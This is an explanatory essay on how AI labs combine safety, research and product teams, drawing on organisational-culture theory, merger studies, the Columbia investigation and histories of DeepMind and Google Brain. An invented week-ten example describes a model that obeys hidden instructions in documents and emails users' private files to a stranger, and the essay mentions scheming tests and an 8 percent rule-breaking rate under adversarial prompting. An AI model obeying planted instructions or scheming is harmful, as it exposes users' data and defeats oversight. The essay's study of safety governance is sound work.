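# How AI labs combine safety, research and product teams

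## The teams in an AI lab and the norms that divide them

An AI lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains AI models. Frontier labs, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, train models that are among the most capable of their time. Each employs people who make models more capable, people who look for the harm that models could do, and people who turn models into services. These groups often developed separately, with different ideas about what to publish, when to release a model and how much risk to accept. Labs keep trying to bring them together. Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023 to move faster and simplify decisions, according to Google DeepMind (2023). Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president role in July 2026. What a lab gains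 or loses from such a move depends on what each group makes, what it needs from the others and what its members take for granted.

### The groups and what they need

Capability research aims to make models do more, or do it better. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) includes in this category anything that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The output is a trained model, which managers can judge quickly by its scores on standard tests, its cost to run and how it compares with rivals. Capability researchers need computing power ("compute") most of all. They also need safety staff to report problems early, while training can still fix them.

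Safety research is meant to find, measure or reduce the harm that models could do. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Anthropic divides its alignment work into "alignment capabilities" research, which invents training methods to make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which checks whether those methods worked and whether they will still work on stronger models. The company compares the first to the blue team in a security exercise, which builds the defences, and the second to the red team, which attacks them.

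Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell. People in the field still argue over whether inventing it counted as safety research (Anthropic thinks it did). A lab can therefore change its count of safety staff without reassigning anyone.

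Safety researchers mostly produce tests, methods and written findings. Under Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for instance, staff examine Claude's patterns of behaviour, try out their methods on deliberately misaligned models, and publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a model and its tests) or in separate risk reports. Anthropic also has an interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, and a "frontier red team", which stress-tests models to learn the full extent of their capabilities. Success is much harder to judge than in capability research. Finding a fault counts as a result, but if no problems appear after a release, the reason might be either good testing or luck.

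Safety researchers depend heavily on the other groups, above all for access to large models. Anthropic argues that small models are not enough because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and convincing evidence that large models are dangerous would probably have to come from studying them. It acknowledges that this research, even when motivated by safety, could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology.

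Monitoring models also takes compute that capability researchers would like to have. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent.

Time is also scarce, and labs differ in how much of it they give to safety testing. For *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked companies whether outside safety tests took place before or after their own staff began using a model widely. One company said before, and another said after. A third had finished only the tests for situational awareness, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) and cyber-offence.

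A product team turns models into services for customers and is responsible for launch dates and usage. Its managers look at revenue, user numbers, reliability and whether launches happen on time. The team needs a finished model, a date it can trust and early notice of what the model will refuse to do, because late changes to a model's behaviour can break features that engineers have already built around it.

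Labs also have policy or responsibility staff, who write the rules for acceptable use, deal with governments and often run the lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. They succeed when a decision still looks defensible after a regulator or journalist asks about it, and they can do little unless the builders tell them what is coming. Some jobs span all the groups. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness who would sit in its Safety Systems organisation and work across research, policy and product teams (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The duties included threat models (accounts of who could do what harm with a model, and how), capability tests and risk thresholds.

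### Culture, and three norms

People who work in one of these groups for years come to see its way of working as the right way. The management scholar Edgar Schein based his definition of organisational culture on that observation. His *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines culture as the pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed while learning to cope with its problems, and that has worked well enough for the group to teach it to newcomers as correct.

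In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010) separates culture into three levels. The surface level consists of visible practices, such as a lab's organisation chart, launch checklist and published safety framework. The middle level consists of stated values, such as a promise to put safety first. The deepest level consists of unstated assumptions, which nobody debates because nobody notices them. One might be that a server failure can change a launch date but a worrying test result never can.

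Visible practices are hard to interpret. Schein's example is that the Egyptians and Mayans both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs, while the Mayan ones were temples as well as tombs. Stated values can mislead too. Hewlett-Packard said it valued teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Assumptions form when a solution works so often that people forget it was once only a proposal. In an AI lab, capability researchers whose fast releases have gone well will learn that fast release is fine, while safety researchers who keep finding faults in the last week before a release will learn that it is reckless. Both lessons are reasonable given each group's experience, but each group will be inclined to find the other foolish. Schein writes that members of a culture dismiss someone who lacks their assumptions as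 a "foreigner" or as "crazy". An executive can redraw the organisation chart in a day, but that changes only the top level of culture in Schein's scheme, not the assumptions beneath it. Schein argues from cases in ordinary companies, so his scheme is better for suggesting where to look in an AI lab than for predicting what will happen there.

Outsiders need unusual access to assess how a lab works internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors see compute allocation and governance records and interview staff. They list safety culture among the things that change slowly and need periodic deep assessment. Compute allocation seems an especially good check on a lab's stated values, since it shows what the lab was willing to spend resources on.

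Three sets of expectations cause much of the friction between groups. One is the publication norm, which covers what results a lab makes public, when, and who approves their release. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capability research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. A scientist who built a career on publishing openly would have to change many habits to work there.

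A release norm sets out what a lab must show before people outside it may use a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Two groups can accept that rule and still disagree about how much reduction is sufficient. Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

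A risk norm sets how much danger is acceptable and who must prove what. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI treats this as an aspiration for now. Such a norm puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue training. Under the opposite norm, training continues until somebody demonstrates a problem, so the two norms can lead to opposite decisions from the same evidence.

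### Ways of combining groups

Integration means bringing groups under common management, tools and goals, which labs can do to different degrees. The mildest arrangement keeps the groups separate and has them meet at a stage review, a decision required before a model moves from training to staff use, or from staff use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows the same sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment. Embedding places safety staff or outside evaluators in the daily work of the people who build models. The table gives the usual form of each arrangement, but real labs mix them.

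| Arrangement | Reporting line | Budget | Right to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, stage review | Separate up to the top executives | Each group has its own | Reviewers can refuse the next stage, unless someone may overrule them |
| Joint project | Staff keep their home managers and share a project lead for a limited time | Both groups contribute | Either manager can withdraw staff; stopping the project takes both, or their superior |
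| Embedding | Safety staff answer to the project lead, or keep a safety manager elsewhere | The project usually supplies the compute | The project lead decides, unless safety staff have a route past the lead |
| Common manager | Both groups keep their heads, who answer to one executive | That executive divides money and compute | That executive settles disputes |
| Full absorption | One group's managers take over the other's staff | The absorbed group loses its own | The absorbing group's managers decide |

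The last column is the hardest to fill in for a real company. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to override the advisory group. The index's reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

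Boards sometimes use their power. The campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board committee, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models".

A safety group is independent to the extent that the managers whose work it judges don't control its budget, reporting line or right to speak. Banks and airlines have worked on securing this kind of independence for decades. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts a scheme that is standard in finance. In the first line, the people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of risk specialists who help and challenge them. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that a board gets a more complete picture when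 it hears from an audit team outside management's control as well as from management.

Schuett lists several well-known weaknesses of the scheme. Risk specialists who sit too close to profit-seekers can pick up their appetite for risk. Those who sit further away may lack the skill to challenge the builders, or may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Extra layers also take time and can breed false security, on the principle that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, such as a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But that survey was small, measured perceptions and covered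 companies quite unlike AI labs, so it is too weak a basis for choosing between a close safety team and a distant one.

### An invented example: week ten of twelve

This case and its numbers are invented. A lab plans to release a model to the public twelve weeks after starting its final training run. At the end of week ten, a safety tester gives the model 200 documents that contain hidden instructions. In three cases, the model follows the instructions and emails a user's private files to a stranger. Retraining the model would take two weeks, and retesting it would take another week. Engineers could instead spend four days building a filter that would catch the known versions of the attack but probably miss others.

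Suppose first that the tester belongs to a separate safety team. The head of safety is the first to hear about the fault. The team spends a week repeating the test, writing up the results and persuading the builders that the fault is real. At the stage review at the end of week eleven, the heads of safety, research and product argue over what to do in front of a senior executive, who decides. If the executive chooses retraining, the model comes out at the end of week fourteen, two weeks late.

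The delay means two weeks of lost sales and some broken promises to customers, and it ties up chips that the next model needs. Research and product bear nearly all of these losses, which makes it easier for the safety team to object and for everyone else to discount the objection. However, there is a written record, and a product head who prefers the filter has to defend it aloud.

Suppose the same tester works inside the training team and reports to the project lead. A nearby engineer learns of the attack within the hour, and the lead learns of it by evening. If retraining starts at once, the model is ready at the end of week thirteen, one week late. A tester who had been on the team from the start might have prevented even that delay by trying the attack on an early version in week six, when the builders could have added the fix to training they had already planned. *A Frontier AI Risk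 Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work before the final training run for much the same reason, to keep the burden down.

But the project lead is also responsible for the launch date. The lead can pick the filter, release on time and tell nobody higher up. A tester whose pay depends on that lead has a reason to agree that three failures in 200 isn't so bad.

Whether a failure rate of 1.5 percent in an artificial test is bad depends partly on the risk norm. If the tester must prove danger, that rate may not be enough to delay a launch. If the builders must prove safety, they have to explain why 10,000 attacks like those in the test would not produce about 150 leaks among real customers.

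The pressure over delay also exists outside the example. OpenAI said in August 2026 that meeting higher security standards in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure.

A lab could also seat the tester with the builders while a safety manager outside the team decides the tester's pay and promotion and holds the power to call a stage review. The lead would still hear from the tester the same evening, and retraining could still finish in week thirteen, but choosing the filter would require the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. The drawbacks are that a second manager must be kept informed, and that the tester needs the daily trust of colleagues while being able to delay their launch.

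## What earlier mergers and accidents showed, 1988–2006

Other industries had to decide where to place the people who checked their work, and who should manage them, long before AI labs did. Management researchers studied what happened to inventors when a larger company took over their firm. Accident investigators studied safety engineers who depended on the programme they were checking. Both found reasons to keep groups apart, to protect working habits in the inventors' case and budgets and authority in the safety engineers'.

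### Four ways for two cultures to adjust

In 1988 Afsaneh Nahavandi and Ali Malekzadeh published a theory of acculturation in mergers in the Academy of Management Review. They took the idea from cross-cultural psychology, which studies how a group changes when it lives alongside a more powerful one. They proposed that an acquired company's staff adjust in one of four ways, depending on how much they want to keep their own culture and how attractive they find the buyer's.

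| | Buyer's culture attracts them | Buyer's culture does not |
|---|---|---|
| They want to keep their own culture | Integration: they keep much of it while working within one organisation | Separation: they stay apart and resist change |
| They care little about keeping it | Assimilation: they willingly adopt the buyer's ways | Deculturation: they lose the old ways without taking up the new |

"Integration" is narrower here than in ordinary business talk, where it covers any move to common management.

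The buyer also has a preference, which depends on how much diversity it tolerates and how closely related the two businesses are. Nahavandi and Malekzadeh predicted that most of the stress would come from a mismatch between the two preferences. Staff who admire the buyer may assimilate gladly, but being made to assimilate will anger staff who expected to keep their own ways.

The paper offered a theory and no data. The merger of Daimler-Benz and Chrysler ten years later fits the theory rather well, though it is easy to fit a theory to one famous failure afterwards. As Weber and Camerer recount in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), people at both companies expected a "merger of equals". Chrysler was then the most profitable American carmaker and had a freewheeling style, while Daimler was formal and structured. The German side came to dominate, many of Chrysler's key executives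 and engineers left, and those who stayed joked that the "Chrysler" in "DaimlerChrysler" was silent. In Nahavandi and Malekzadeh's terms, Chrysler's staff had expected integration and got an attempt at assimilation.

### A merger in the laboratory

Researchers who study real mergers have trouble showing that culture caused the outcome. People who quit after a bad merger don't fill in the questionnaire, people who stayed after a good one may remember the two firms as more alike than they were, and nobody can observe how the firms would have done apart. Weber and Camerer therefore staged small mergers with students at Caltech and Carnegie Mellon University.

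Two students formed a "firm", and each had the same 16 pictures of office scenes. In each round, the experimenter showed one student, the "manager", eight of the pictures in a particular order. The manager described them in any words, and the other student, the "employee", had to pick out the same eight in the same order. Each student earned a dollar per round, minus a third of a cent for every second they took, so a one-minute round paid 80 cents. They played 20 rounds and swapped roles after each one.

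The first descriptions were long. One pair began by describing a picture's three people, their ties and hair, and the charts on their two computers, but some rounds later they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture after a professor whose class they were both taking. In the experiment, this private shorthand represented culture because it was shared knowledge that made a pair fast and that a stranger could not follow.

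Then the experimenters merged two firms, choosing at random which took over the other. One student from the acquiring firm managed the remaining ten rounds, describing the pictures to two employees at once: their old partner and a newcomer from the acquired firm. The fourth student took no further part. The experimenters ran 11 of these sessions.

| Stage | Average completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
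| Round 1 | 249 |
| Round 10 | 95 |
| Round 20 | 48 |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 |
| All ten rounds after the merger, as subjects forecast | 69 |
| All ten rounds after the merger, actual | 86 |

In all 11 sessions, times were longer in the five rounds after the merger than in the five rounds before it. The merger slowed even the manager's old partner, who already knew the shorthand but took 114 seconds in the first merged round, compared with 146 for the newcomer. By the fourth round the two were equally fast. To check whether the larger group size caused the slowdown, Weber and Camerer also ran five sessions with groups of three from the start. Those groups were about as fast as the pairs.

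A reviewer of the paper pointed out that the merged firms had one advantage, which was that each employed three people instead of four. This saved a quarter of the wages, so a merged firm could take 69 seconds a round and still match the old firms on cost. The merged firms took longer than that in the first five rounds and less time from the sixth.

Before the merger, subjects forecast the merged firm's average time. They could see both firms' full records, and the student who dropped out would win $10 for a forecast within three seconds of the truth, or $4 for one within 20. Even so, 33 of the 43 forecasts were too optimistic. Compared with the 52-second pace, subjects expected the merger to add 17 seconds a round, but it added 34. Their average forecast happened to equal the time at which the merger would break even over the ten rounds, but the merger did not break even.

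Participants also blamed each other. On a nine-point scale of competence, acquired employees rated their old partner 6.7 and their new manager 4.8. The manager's old partner rated the manager 7.3 and the acquired employee 6.2, while agreeing that the acquired employee had the harder job. Managers also rated the acquired employee lower, but that difference was not statistically significant. In one session, a manager and an acquired employee spent nearly a minute on a picture that the manager knew as "coffee mugs" and the employee knew as "cupboard in back". When the employee asked whether there was a cupboard, the annoyed manager told her to just look for the mugs.

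The experiment had only eleven sessions, all with students, and Weber and Camerer call the shorthand only a metaphor for culture. A bigger limitation for AI labs is that all the participants wanted the same thing. The slowdown came from misunderstanding, and practice removed most of it within ten rounds. A safety team and a product team may understand each other and still disagree about how much testing a release needs, and there is no reason to expect practice to resolve that. Weber and Camerer list conflict of interest among the things they left out, and they suspect that groups with different specialisms would find each other's shorthand even harder to understand. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people underestimate how much a merger slows work than evidence of how long the slowdown lasts.

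The experiment also doesn't show what helps merged teams, and it didn't test two ideas that sound sensible. Some subjects asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began. A McKinsey consultant suggested to Weber and Camerer that companies give merged staff an entirely new task, so that neither side could fall back on its old habits.

### Coordination against autonomy

The laboratory mergers had no benefit beyond the saved wage, but real buyers expect one. Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006), in *Organizing for innovation*, studied large, established companies that buy small technology firms. These buyers want to coordinate the small firm's technology with their own, which is easier when the engineers share managers, schedules and tools. They also want the small firm to keep exploring, which depends on leaving it some autonomy. Structural integration, which absorbs the small firm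 into the buyer's organisation, improves coordination but reduces the small firm's autonomy.

They measured success by whether new products appeared. Structural integration made a new product less likely for firms that had not launched one before the purchase and, immediately after the purchase, for every kind of firm. These effects faded as a firm's line of innovation developed. A plausible reason is that a team still looking for its first product relies on informal habits that a reorganisation disrupts, whereas a team with a working product has more to gain from the buyer's engineers and customers. If so, the timing of integration matters about as much as the decision to integrate.

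The answer also depends on what the buyer wants. Puranam and Srikanth, in *What they know vs. what they do* (2007), found that integration helped buyers use an acquired firm's existing knowledge in their own innovation, but made the firm a poorer source of continuing innovation. Experienced buyers limited this disruption better than novices did, though there was no evidence that they gained more coordination from integration. Similarly, absorbing a safety team may help a lab build the team's existing tests into its training process, but leave the team less able to develop new ones.

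Some groups can coordinate without a merger. *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (2009), by Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri, argues that companies integrate an acquired firm because its work and theirs depend on each other, and that structural integration is less necessary when the two sides already have common ground. In the picture task, two pairs who already called the picture "PowerPoint" would not have needed a shared manager to teach them the word.

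### What happened to the inventors

Patent applications name their inventors, so researchers can use them to follow individual scientists through a takeover. In *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006) tracked 3,933 inventors at acquired pharmaceutical companies this way. They found strong support for their predictions that integration would generally reduce the inventors' productivity, and that productivity would fall most among those who lost the most social status and centrality in the combined company.

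The finding about status is the more useful of the two for AI labs. A scientist whom colleagues consulted and whose projects set the agenda in a small firm can become peripheral in a big one without any change in pay or title, so the loss won't appear on an organisation chart. Scientists with the most standing have the most to lose, so the harm may fall on the people the buyer was paying for.

A fall in an acquired firm's patent count may not mean a loss to society, though. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) distinguishes inventors who go on patenting for an unrelated company from those who move to a role that no longer produces patents. Both groups disappear from the acquired firm's count, and the firm suffers from losing either. But the first group's ideas still reach the world, and the second may be doing useful work that isn't patented.

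Patents at least suggest that the pharmaceutical result was not a fluke. Hitt, Hoskisson and colleagues (1991), in *Effects of Acquisitions on R&D Inputs and Outputs*, had already found that acquisitions reduced both research spending and patenting relative to a company's size. Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, found that inventors from acquired firms were less productive than inventors at firms that had not been acquired, and that their productivity converged with that of the buyer's inventors. Inventors from acquired firms were more productive when the two firms' routines overlapped a lot and their skills overlapped moderately. This may be because shared routines save people from relearning how to work, while people with identical skills have little to teach each other.

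Firms can also mix people without merging structures. *Inventor Commingling* (2016), a working paper on technology acquisitions, separates structural integration from "commingling", in which inventors from both firms work on the same teams. Structural integration reduced innovation after the merger, while commingling increased it, and commingling worked better in firms that were less structurally integrated. Buyers might mix teams only where they already expect good results, so to help isolate the effect, the paper uses direct flights between the two firms' locations, which make mixing easier but should otherwise have little effect on how inventive the merged firm is. This merger finding is the most relevant to embedding safety staff, because it suggests that the gains came from daily contact and much of the harm came from the reorganisation around it.

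### Columbia and the dependence of safety staff

The merger studies all measure success by products or patents. A safety group's best work may be delaying a product, which would count as a loss by those measures. Accident investigations are a better guide to how integration affects people whose job is to object.

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

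In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The normal rule was that somebody had to prove the shuttle safe, but the worried engineers had to prove it unsafe, even though nobody had announced a new policy.

Safety staff attended the meetings but were passive and did not give dissenting engineers a way to be heard. The board thought this was largely because they depended for money and support on the shuttle programme they were supposed to be checking, and because the safety office at NASA headquarters had no direct authority over them. NASA had created that office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when an earlier commission called for stronger and more independent safety oversight. In the board's view, NASA had never delivered the oversight that commission intended.

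The board's main organisational recommendation was an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety organisation.

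Control over waivers and anomalies matters more than it may seem. Managers had classified foam strikes in a way that meant nobody had to find the foam dangerous, rather than overruling such a finding. A safety group's power to veto a launch is limited if it can act only on problems that the programme has agreed to call problems.

The board wanted NASA to bring its engineering knowledge together while keeping the power to judge that knowledge separate. Among the same recommendations, it told NASA to reorganise the office that integrated the shuttle's parts so that it could cover all of them, including the orbiter.

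### Culture as something a lab can install

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of disasters aimed at AI developers, argues against expecting safety to follow from adding a component, such as the independent authority in the Columbia report. It draws on the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture "like an operating system to be installed". According to the paper, a safety culture makes some actions possible and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but people still have to take them. Whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

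They are sharper on critics, and what they say mostly supports the Columbia board. High-risk engineering projects often appoint someone to look for the worst case, but experiments on devil's advocates have found little benefit when the dissent is not authentic or when others regard it as a formality. A critic without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. Their extreme case is Challenger, where engineers warned repeatedly against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for, but their dissent did not control the decision.

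Silicon Valley Bank was closer to an ordinary company. Its risk department ran a stress test, which showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department's specialists had the right data and a formal role, but the department responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model, which removed the inconvenient result. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

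Kroll and colleagues do think some arrangements help, such as the "error budget" used in the software industry by site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and once a service exceeds that limit, the team postpones new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but the culture deliberately makes this difficult, and an override requires a written postmortem. The standard textbook, from Google, claims that the budget removes the politics between reliability engineers and product developers. Kroll and colleagues reply that it moves the politics to an earlier date, when leaders commit themselves. That seems right, and the earlier date helps because people find it easier to agree on a limit before they know whose launch it will delay.

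The paper starts from disasters and works back to the rushed schedules and ignored warnings that preceded them, but plenty of organisations with the same problems never have a disaster. Its cases can therefore show how a safeguard failed, but not how much it reduced the risk. The paper also sets aside risk "from AI" itself and concentrates on harm from systems in use, which leaves out much of what frontier labs' alignment staff work on.

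### What carries over to AI labs

The argument about dependence applies best to AI labs, because it rests on who pays, who promotes and who classifies a problem, none of which is specific to spacecraft. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power as one sign of bad incentives in AI development.

The board's remedy is harder to apply to AI labs. A body that controls waivers needs a written requirement to waive, and NASA had required that the tank not shed debris. Labs' standards can be looser, such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized". An independent authority would first have to decide what counts as sufficient, which takes a close knowledge of the models that distant reviewers may lack.

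A model launch also differs from a shuttle launch because a lab can withdraw or modify a model that runs on its own servers, while nobody could patch Columbia in orbit. For harms that build up slowly and can be reversed, fast detection after release may be more useful than a long review before it. This reasoning fails if the model's weights have been published or stolen, or if the model does damage during training, before any launch review.

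The inventor studies apply best when a larger company has bought a research lab. They apply less well when a company moves its own safety team under its own head of research, because the two groups already share an employer and many of their tools, so there may be less misunderstanding to overcome. Loss of status could still hurt, and AI researchers can easily leave over it. Kroll and colleagues note that leading experts can choose among competing firms and do change employers based on how serious they think a company is about safety.

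Repeating the inventor studies on AI labs would also raise a measurement problem. AI researchers have long presented their work in papers more than in patents, and a merger may change how much a lab publishes. If the new managers approve fewer papers, the paper count falls even when the researchers are doing more than before. A drop after a merger could therefore reflect greater secrecy or lower productivity.

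Together, the commingling result and the Columbia report support seating safety staff with the builders but funding and managing them from outside the team, although neither tested that arrangement. Schuett's worry that reviewers may pick up their neighbours' appetite for risk still applies.

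## Separate labs with separate norms, 2014–2022

Google owned two large AI research groups for nine years before it merged them. It started Brain internally in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, on terms meant to keep DeepMind somewhat separate. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work, and several of its senior staff left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. These labs hired from the same small pool of researchers, but each had its own funding and early successes, and they drew different lessons about publishing and release.

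### DeepMind keeps its distance

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In an interview with Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said that Hassabis and Legg bonded over a lecture Legg gave on safety. In the lecture, Legg projected that AI systems might be cleverer than humans by about 2030 and might start to threaten them.

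Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for around $500 million. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology, and Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described the board as a reported condition of the deal. According to Mallaby, the terms also ruled out military uses and required the oversight committee to be separate from Google's corporate leadership. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's *1843* magazine in 2019 that a written agreement also gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) that DeepMind might build.

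It is hard to establish what the board did. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography quotes a passage about a DeepMind safety board meeting at Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and then backed OpenAI, which Hassabis regarded as a double-cross. That meeting must have preceded OpenAI's launch in December 2015. But Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), citing The Guardian, dated the promised board's first meeting to early 2016 and said its members and subjects remained a mystery. Mallaby concludes that Google "kind of reneged". These accounts may describe two boards, or one that started badly. In either case, outsiders could not check whether a board had ever changed a decision.

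In October 2017, DeepMind announced a more visible body, a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society, with outside fellows to advise it (Legassick and Harding, 2017, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*). The announcement's premise was that all AI applications should stay under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes. The unit would study the effects of AI and help technologists put ethics into practice, but the announcement gave it no power to stop a project. Silicon Republic noted that the unit was not the board promised in 2014.

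Meanwhile, Mallaby said, DeepMind's Hassabis privately pressed Google for an independent safety oversight board from 2016 to 2019, in an effort called Project Mario. Mallaby learned of it through leaks, and DeepMind's general counsel tried to tell him he could not publish it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off talks over DeepMind's independence in late April. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises the Journal's story, which said that DeepMind's managers had proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Mallaby writes that the campaign for independence faded after 2019, about two years before the Journal's date for the end of the talks. Both accounts could be right if the serious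 pressure ended first and the formal talks continued.

A board of that kind has the weakness that the Columbia investigators found at NASA, because the reviewers are responsible for the business whose work they review. Hassabis has since argued to Mallaby for staying close anyway, because someone who joins the team and understands the pressures on a corporation takes part in decisions and can speak up for safety when it matters. Mallaby calls this a "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance", and it does depend entirely on one person's judgement and standing. The argument still has some merit, because an overseer outside the company might have been freer to object but known much less about what was wrong.

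DeepMind lost the argument over its legal status but kept considerable freedom in its research. Its best-known projects ran for years and led to papers in scientific journals. AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go better than any human, appeared in Nature in 2016. DeepMind began work the same year on AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins. DeepMind won an international prediction contest with AlphaFold in 2018, rebuilt the system and won again by a wide margin in 2020. John Jumper and colleagues published the method and code in Nature in July 2021.

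Google could afford to let DeepMind wait five years for a result, which few product teams could have done. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 showed that it had lost £477 million and that its parent company had waived £1.1 billion of debt. DeepMind contributed to Google's services, for example with a more natural computer voice for Google Assistant. But Alba and Love (2023) wrote in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside the company typically saw it as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in products. Until 2023, Google's parent, Alphabet, reported DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets", alongside investments with less immediate impact.

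In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow rules, such as not making threats, and to support its answers with evidence from the web. People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8 percent of the time. DeepMind called Sparrow a research model and did not open it to the public. With no launch date to meet, DeepMind could publish the 8 percent rate as a research finding and work on lowering it.

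### Brain publishes its methods and Google holds back a chatbot

Brain's researchers worked much closer to Google's products and, for most of the decade, were at least as open as DeepMind's. In 2015 Google released TensorFlow, Brain's software for building neural networks, for anyone to use. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Brain or elsewhere in Google Research, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. Google released the language model BERT in 2018 and was using it in its search engine a year later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes one public benefit of such releases: people can adapt an open model to languages with too little text to train one from scratch.

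Sharing research and software probably did Google little harm at first. Papers attracted researchers, future employees learned Google's tools through its free software, and rivals who read about BERT still lacked a search engine to use it in. Openness could do more harm if rivals used the research to build a new kind of product. As Alba and Love point out, the transformer came from Google Research and also powered OpenAI's ChatGPT.

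Google was far more willing to publish chatbot research than to release a chatbot. In January 2020 Brain researchers described Meena, which could hold a conversation on almost any subject, but Google decided against a public demonstration while it studied the risks. Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind the work, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a public release. Executives refused, saying the system did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

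The technical evidence partly supported the executives. In *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (2022), Romal Thoppilan and colleagues measured whether the system's answers were sensible and interesting, safe, and backed by outside sources. Larger models gave more sensible and interesting answers, with much smaller gains in safety and sourcing. Training on people's judgements and letting the model look things up improved safety and accuracy, but LaMDA still fell short of human performance on both.

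That finding doesn't show what Google should have done. No chatbot of the time could meet the standard of human performance, and by holding LaMDA back, Google learned less about how the public would use it. In August 2022 Google compromised by letting small groups of people try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

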